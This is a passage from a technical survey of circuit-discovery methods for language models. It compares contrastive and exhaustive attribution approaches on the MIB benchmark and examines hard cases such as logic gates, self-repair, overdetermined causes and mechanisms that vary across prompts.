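| Order, repetition | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Repetition | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Repetition, giver | 1 | 0.50 |

When ablated heads are set to their contrast activations, the repetition and giver heads look like the complete mechanism. The ablated order head still adds its 4 points, because its contrast value is the same as its clean value. Setting ablated heads to zero instead removes those points and halves the score of the two-head circuit. At either size, the exhaustive circuit scores higher than the contrastive one under zero ablation and lower under contrast ablation.

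MIB's IOI prompts leave much of the model's computation intact in this way. In one clean prompt, Nick and John spend time at a car dealership before "Nick offered a nail to", and the contrast prompt changes only the second "Nick" to "Bob". Ablation therefore leaves everything the model computes before that name unchanged. A contrastive circuit needs no edges to reproduce this part of the computation, whereas routes use some of their limited number of edges on it.

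The logit difference adds a further mismatch, because it gives no credit for components that raise both names equally, which routes may include.

EAP's scores give a rough idea of the size of the handicap. EAP with mean activations differs from EAP with contrast activations only in the value it subtracts, but its CMD on GPT-2 small is 0.27 instead of 0.03. That difference is 60% of the gap between EAP with contrast activations and routes. Mueller and colleagues expected contrast activations to do better because these match the evaluation more closely and isolate the distinction that the prompt pairs capture.

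But across all 11 combinations the change makes EAP worse by only 0.10, a fifth of the 0.50 gap between EAP and routes. On IOI in Llama-3.1 the difference is 0.03 out of 0.88. This comparison may understate the handicap. Activations averaged over IOI prompts still contain the signal that a name should come next, so EAP with mean activations also leaves out some of the machinery that routes include. It also targets the logit difference, as the evaluation does.

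Routes do best on arithmetic, where the contrast prompt replaces both numbers, for example changing "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" to "The sum of 42 and 29 is:". This changes more of the relevant computation than replacing a single name does, so less of it survives ablation without being included in the circuit. The result also fits the idea that narrow contrasts put routes at a disadvantage, although it comes from only one task on one model.

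A bias towards contrastive circuits cannot easily explain why routes do worse than random. On IOI in Llama-3.1, routes have a CPR of 0.11 on the private set. A curve that never fell below zero would score at least 0.25, as method C does, so faithfulness must have been negative at some circuit sizes. At those sizes, the circuit gave the correct name less of an advantage over the other name than the fully ablated model did. Using edges on shared machinery would leave faithfulness near zero, as it does for the toy model's order head, rather than make it negative.

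A more likely cause is that the proximity formula measures a component's share of a state but not whether the component supports or opposes the correct answer. If a circuit keeps an opposing component but omits the ones that outweigh it, the logit difference falls.

The greedy search may also be partly responsible for the low scores. An edge that supplies 60% of an unimportant head's input ranks above one that supplies 5% of the final state, so the search can follow a minor branch a long way before it returns to the main one. Ferrando and Voita's original procedure keeps every edge above a threshold, so it doesn't need to rank them. The MIB scores therefore measure how well routes rank edges, a use their designers did not have in mind.

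### A model with a known circuit

To avoid relying on ablation alone, Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to solve IOI with a circuit they knew in advance. They could then check the edge scores against that circuit. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit outranks a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

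| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 |
| EAP, contrast activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending input embeddings | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 |

Most of the contrastive advantage disappears when the test doesn't use contrast ablation. In that case, routes tie with the version of EAP-IG that has the best overall results in the rest of the benchmark, and EAP does better with mean activations than with contrast activations, although the reverse is usually true.

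Results from one small model are limited evidence. Because the model was trained to predict indirect objects, it probably has little of the general-purpose machinery that makes contrastive and exhaustive methods give different results in a real language model. AUROC also gives equal weight to the whole ranking of edges, whereas a circuit consists of the top few.

Exact patching measures the true effect of each edge, yet it ranked the edges worse than chance here. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.48, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They add that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of ablating many together, which is what a faithfulness test measures.

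### Later results on MIB

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that extended the benchmark. It covers eight methods from three teams, all scored with contrast ablation. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask over the edges. This raised CPR for IOI on GPT-2 small from 1.85, with EAP-IG alone, to 2.43.

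Another team noticed that an edge can score positively on some samples of prompts and negatively on others. The team resampled the prompts and dropped edges with unstable signs, which produced some of the best CMD scores, but also a poor 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG scored 0.14. There was little room for improvement on IOI, since several methods already had a CMD of 0.03 or less.

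The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), scores whole paths from the input embeddings to the logits. It can either remove a path's effect or replace it with the effect the path would have on the contrast prompt. Comparing the two versions under both kinds of ablation would directly test neutrality, but the published scores cover only replacement. The replacement version had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, so matching the search to the evaluation doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

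In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) change how EAP computes its gradients to address a problem caused by attention. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information, lowering the score of either has no effect because the softmax shifts attention to the other. The gradient is therefore close to zero for both. Their method, GIM, computes the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, which approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. It also holds the normalisation scale fixed and corrects for double counting where two quantities are multiplied.

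GIM reached an average CPR of 2.13 on the public test set, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP, 0.40 for routes and 0.27 for random circuits. On CMD, Edin and colleagues found GIM and EAP-IG about equal. They suggest that GIM is mainly better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR because that metric keeps the sign of each score.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used relevance patching (RelP), which treats attention weights, normalisation scales and part of each neuron's activation function as constants in the backward pass. Like GIM, it halves the gradient at some multiplications. For example, if a model computes $x \cdot x$ with $x = 3$, the output is 9, but multiplying the input by the gradient gives 3 × 6 = 18, so halving the gradient restores the correct total. Across the Llama-3.1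 tasks in MIB, RelP had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as EAP and slightly better than EAP-IG at 0.10. Routes averaged 0.59 and random circuits 0.74.

The trained method in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has the highest score so far, averaging 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It gives every component or edge a score and draws a random circuit size at each training step. It blends the lower-ranked parts towards their contrast activations, then adjusts the scores so that the remaining circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as possible. Training on random sizes produces a single ranking that works for both small and large circuits.

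A CPR of 5.6 is far from faithful, because it means that the circuits' preference for the correct answer, measured relative to the fully ablated model, is on average more than five times as strong as the full model's. By the bound given earlier, the same circuits would have an average CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than random. This is mostly a criticism of the score, since the method accepts other training objectives. *Matryoshka Attribution* itself points out that faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can make up for poor values at others.

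It also criticises CPR for giving too much weight to large circuits. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, while circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for less than 1% of it. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, and the greater-than circuit that ACDC found has only 68. The circuits people might study therefore have almost no influence on the score, and CMD has the same problem.

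The paper's alternative, compactness, is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit scores the clean answer above the contrast answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The trained method's lead over integrated gradients shrinks on this measure, and integrated gradients does slightly better for some kinds of component. Compactness corrects how circuit sizes are weighted, but it doesn't make the test more neutral, because training and evaluation both still use contrast activations.

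### What a fairer test would measure

A fair test would score every circuit under at least two kinds of ablation and report the results separately. Replacing activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt tests whether the circuit accounts for the difference between the two prompts. Replacing them with averages over varied text tests whether the circuit can produce the answer without the components that both prompts use. These averages can disrupt later layers, which optimal ablation would limit.

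The neuron study by Arora, Wu and colleagues comes closer to this design than MIB does. Its task is subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The researchers searched for circuits of neurons in Llama-3.1 8B with contrast sentences ("The parent") and without them, where they used zero as the baseline. They tested both sets of circuits with mean ablation. With contrast sentences, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. RelP outperformed integrated gradients with and without contrast sentences, so its advantage does not depend on paired prompts. However, in both cases the researchers searched for neurons that affect the difference between two verb forms, and their mean ablation preserves whatever the task's sentences have in common because the means are taken over those sentences.

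They also measured completeness, which reverses the faithfulness test by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, none of the behaviour remains, so the ideal score is 0. Setting the toy model's repetition and giver heads to zero leaves a logit difference of 4, half the original, because the circuit is missing the order head. Using contrast activations instead would give a perfect 0 even though the order head is still missing, so completeness is no more neutral than faithfulness unless the ablation changes too. Mueller and colleagues left this measure out of MIB because damaging only part of a circuit can be enough to destroy the behaviour, so a good score doesn't prove that the circuit is complete.

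The output measure should also match the claim about the circuit. Logit difference suits a claim that the circuit determines which of two names the model predicts, while KL divergence suits a claim that the circuit explains everything that contributes to the answer.

Even a well-chosen faithfulness score can rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits that have the same size and come from the same discovery method, and checks which behaves better on held-out data. When activations from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. Such errors make small differences between the leading contrastive methods hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.59 and 0.09.

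Testing the methods on a larger model with a known circuit could settle more of the question. Researchers could train the model on several tasks that share some components, so that they would know which edges are general-purpose and which serve only one task. They could then score the two groups separately, so that a method would no longer be penalized for finding edges that the task needs but that don't show up in the contrast.

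## Hard cases for both families

A tiny network with known wiring can show where the components that contribute to an output differ from those that cause the difference between two prompts' outputs. In the toy model, the heads' contributions were additive, so tracing and patching disagreed only about what the two prompts had in common. When components interact, the two approaches can disagree even if the prompts share nothing.

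### Two gates

Suppose a component C receives two inputs, A and B. Each input writes 1 into C on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. C switches on when its total input is at least 1 if it is an OR gate, or at least 2 if it is an AND gate. Either way, C is on in the clean run, where it adds 1 to the logit difference, and off in the contrast run.

The table shows how much the logit difference changes when a researcher noises inputs (puts their contrast values into the clean run) or denoises one (puts its clean value into the contrast run), along with each input's share in an additive trace:

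| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Noising both inputs | Share of each input in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The patching results follow the pattern of Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates. Only denoising reveals a single input of the OR gate, and only noising reveals a single input of the AND gate. The trace divides C's total input of 2 equally in both cases. It cannot be used to distinguish the gates because they differ only in C's threshold, which is not part of the sum.

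An even split is not unique to exhaustive methods. The average of the noising and denoising effects is also one half for both gates. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. EAP-IG would also score the two inputs equally if the gates were smooth, because blending the prompts raises both inputs together.

Patching in both directions shows whether C is an AND gate or an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads are redundant. But patching in both directions can still miss inputs that matter. Suppose C has three inputs and turns on when at least two are active. Noising one input leaves the other two active, so C stays on, and denoising one input activates only that one, so C stays off. Every single-input patch therefore has zero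 effect, although the three inputs together fully determine what C does. The trace gives each input a third of the credit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit resemble an OR gate whose second input stays idle until the first fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a person played. They scored each layer both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

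For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller than the first. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct contributions with the layer removed. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they removed attention layer 18. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was removed.

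In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2 points lowers the logit by only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the remaining 30% large enough to detect in most cases. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its backup behaviour must have a cause other than the dropout that Wang and colleagues had suggested.

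Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution.

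Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct logit rose after a head was removed. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the result of removing them. A researcher therefore cannot convert a traced contribution into an ablation effect by applying a fixed reduction such as 70%.

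Part of the repair doesn't involve a backup component at all. It comes from the final layer normalisation, whose scale $S$ grows with the length of the residual stream vector. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the scale falls to $S'$ and the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

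For example, if the logit is 10, the head's contribution is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most. Resample ablation of the head lowered the scale on 91% of these tokens, and zero ablation lowered it on all of them. Exhaustive methods treat the scale as a constant, so they cannot predict this part of the response.

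Tracing a normal run triggers none of these reactions, but it gives an idle backup head a score of zero, the same as a head unrelated to the task. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour could delete every head the trace identifies and still leave much of the behaviour intact. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by combining the two approaches. They traced the model, removed a component, and traced the model again.

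### Overdetermined causes

On the simple counterfactual account of causation, one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. Andreas and Günther describe a standard counterexample in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window, and either rock would have been enough to break it. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so on this account neither throw caused it to break.

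Mueller argues that interpretability research also has this problem, because ablating one component at a time is the same test. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to the input of a sigmoid, which would otherwise be −3. With both neurons active, the output is almost exactly 1. Removing either one lowers the output by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. A researcher who keeps only components with an individual effect above 0.1 would discard both neurons.

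Philosophers call this case overdetermination, and distinguish it from preemption, in which one cause acts first and makes the other unnecessary. Backup heads are an example of preemption. They are easier to find because a researcher can ablate a head already known to matter and look for components that become important afterwards. With overdetermination, neither cause stands out, so there is no obvious component to ablate first. GPT-2 small has 12,090 possible pairs of components, about 620,000 groups of three, and more than 500 million pairs of edges.

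Mueller argues that even a few missed components may matter in a search this large, because the omissions may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. One objection is that effects in neural networks are graded, so a redundant component usually still has some measurable effect. Mueller accepts that this helps, but points out that researchers then apply a threshold, which turns the graded effects back into a yes-or-no decision.

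The evidence so far supports the second reply more than Mueller's argument might suggest. He acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their effects usually add up, and each one remains detectable. Preemption, in contrast, is well documented.

Mueller recommends ablating active components and also activating inactive ones. Activating components corresponds to denoising and would find both neurons in the example, since switching on either one raises the output from 0.05 to 0.95. It would not help with the gate that needs two of its three inputs. For such cases, he suggests greedy searches over sets of components and practising on toy models with built-in redundant causes.

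One could also give up the counterfactual test. Andreas and Günther (2022) propose that an event is a cause if the effect still follows from it after we set aside the information about whether the effect occurred. Both throws then count as causes. Mueller doubts that such theories could provide good evidence about networks, because causes would be hard to tell apart from strong correlations. He prefers the counterfactual theory, since it is easy to intervene on a network.

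An exhaustive trace would list both neurons, with equal contributions. Mueller compares information flow routes to a theory in which a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect, but he cautions that similarity between vectors does not guarantee a causally faithful circuit. Even an exact division of the input would show that both neurons contributed, but not whether the output needed both.

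### Components that cancel or oppose

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show that an ablation effect of zero can have two quite different causes. One component writes a value, a later component responds to it, and the output is the sum of the two. Here the first component normally writes 3:

| Mechanism | Run | First component | Later component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
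| Erasure | First component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair | First component removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the first component has no effect on the output in either case. A trace of the intact run distinguishes the two cases, because a contribution of −3 appears only with erasure. But a reader who looks only at the largest positive contributions would credit the first component with 3 points in both cases, even though the erased value never reaches the output.

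Partial erasure seems to be common in recent models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second then undoes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

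A layer can partly cancel the previous layer's output even in ordinary runs, without any ablation. When researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. If a layer adds 5 points to an answer and the next subtracts 1, a trace shows 5 and −1. Removing the first layer lowers the total by only 4, because the correction disappears too.

The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence comparing contrastive and exhaustive methods comes from GPT-2 small, so it may understate how much the methods' scores differ in models where layers correct each other.

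Opposing components also make a finished circuit hard to judge. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the logit difference and a third subtracts 4, for a total of 4. A circuit containing only one of the positive heads also gives 4, so it looks perfectly faithful under zero ablation while missing two of the three heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises a circuit that favours the right answer too strongly, but it would not detect this one, because its output is correct. A trace that keeps the sign of each contribution lists all three heads.

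A component's effects can also cancel each other out. Mueller borrows an example in which a hiker survives a rolling boulder by ducking. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder too. Similarly, a component might lower a logit by 5 directly and raise it by 5 through a later component. Patching gives it a total effect of zero, but an attribution graph would rank it as influential because the graph adds up the absolute strengths of all paths.

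Kramár and colleagues found near-cancellation of this kind in two components that ordinary attribution patching had badly underrated. The direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect in one and 5.35 times in the other.

A component with little or no effect on the output can still help explain an intermediate step. Mueller looked at a feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that helps continue lists such as "1, 2, 3,". A circuit selected by effects on the final output included this feature but nothing leading into it. When he searched for the feature's own causes, he found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

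### Several mechanisms for one task

A model may use different mechanisms on different prompts for the same task, whereas each example so far has had one correct account of how the model produces its output. Using ACC++ on IOI, Franco and colleagues found that circuits group by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits group first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages also have more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 for differences in syntax and 0.88 for family relationship, though based on only six pairs of languages.

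Contrastive methods find similar variation between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* used a refinement of EAP-IG to score edges separately for each of 1,000 prompts. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, a patch based on another prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones.

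*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a broader test. The researchers wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit from one version remained faithful on another. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of versions:

| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
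|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means keeping track of which object goes with which container. For example, a prompt might put a key in one box and a rose in another, then ask what the first box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

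The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure could just mean that one version needs everything the other needs plus something more. Edge overlap is a poor substitute for the transfer test, since the median overlap was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

Some of this variation could come from the contrast prompts, which change with the task. ACC++ still finds groups without using contrast prompts, so contrast prompts are unlikely to explain all of the variation.

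*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in unlimited ways. The researchers hoped that models trained to have mostly zero weights would use one circuit for all templates, but found little evidence of this. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. Still, the number of mechanisms need not grow with the number of phrasings. The 15 wordings in the ACC++ study produced only two main groups in GPT-2 small, and every sequence-completion circuit transferred both ways.

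### Averaging over prompts

Most circuit studies average each component's score over a dataset, which can merge several mechanisms into one. Suppose a model uses component X on one template and component Y on another, while a shared component helps on both:

| Component | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Based on the exhaustive averages, the circuit appears to have three equally important components, although the model never uses X and Y together. A threshold of 3 would leave the circuit empty, even though X or Y supplies most of the answer on every prompt. If the contrast prompts cancelled the shared component, the contrastive averages would be 0 for that component and 2 each for X and Y, so X and Y would still appear to belong to one circuit.

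Averaging can also hide a component whose effect changes sign. The toy model's order head adds 4 points when the correct name comes first and subtracts 4 when it comes second, so its average contribution over a balanced dataset is zero. Kramár and colleagues prevent this cancellation by taking the absolute value of the effect for each pair of prompts before averaging. The head then scores 4, but the score no longer shows whether the head helps or harms. Counting how often a head is active, as Ferrando and Voita do, also prevents cancellation but loses the sign.

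A faithfulness test may not reveal the mixture. The researchers behind *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* deliberately combined addition and entity binding in one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

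The circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding performed at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit therefore looks like a combination of two mechanisms rather than a third one that handles both tasks.

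To address this, the researchers group prompts with similar edge scores before averaging, then find a circuit for each group. This separated different tasks completely. Within a single task, there were seven pairs of versions whose circuits did not transfer in either direction. The new circuits clearly divided the two versions between them in four of these pairs, compared with two with random grouping. For the other pairs of versions, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that need further testing.

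### One circuit per query

The alternative is to explain one prompt at a time, but this takes more than leaving out the averaging step. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that 1,000-edge EAP-IG circuits for individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a single circuit of the same size based on the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Averaging over prompts mixes mechanisms, but it also reduces noise in the gradients.

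Faithfulness is itself unstable on a single prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives an example in which the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. Such extreme values mostly arise because the model behaves almost the same on the clean and contrast prompts, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Wu and Barez therefore limit the score to the range from 0 to 1. If $f$ is ordinary faithfulness, their score is

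$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min(|1 - f|,\, 1)$$

A circuit that overshoots by 30% scores 0.7, the same as one that falls short by 30%.

To find better circuits, they use a method called best-of-N sampling:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score the model's edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Test all ten on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

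On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found by scoring edges on the original prompt alone needed 51.7% of the edges to reach that level. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did no better than using the original alone, perhaps because averaging lowered the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

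The method selects the best circuit using the same test and prompt on which it reports the result, so some of the improvement could be luck. Wu and Barez offer two pieces of evidence against this. For one IOI prompt, 66 edges appeared in every 500-edge circuit, including the one based on the whole dataset. They also removed gender-related features from circuits for 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun. The average gap in probability between "he" and "she" was 0.542, and it fell by 0.063 when the features came from the best circuits and by 0.011 when they came from the worst. The best circuits therefore capture something that the worst ones miss, but removing their features left most of the bias.

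Different wordings have been found to activate different circuits, so a paraphrase may rely on a different mechanism from the original prompt. The last step reduces this problem, because the circuit found with such a paraphrase should fail on the original prompt. The method still needs a contrast prompt for every query, so whatever the two prompts share cancels out, no matter how many paraphrases the researcher tries.
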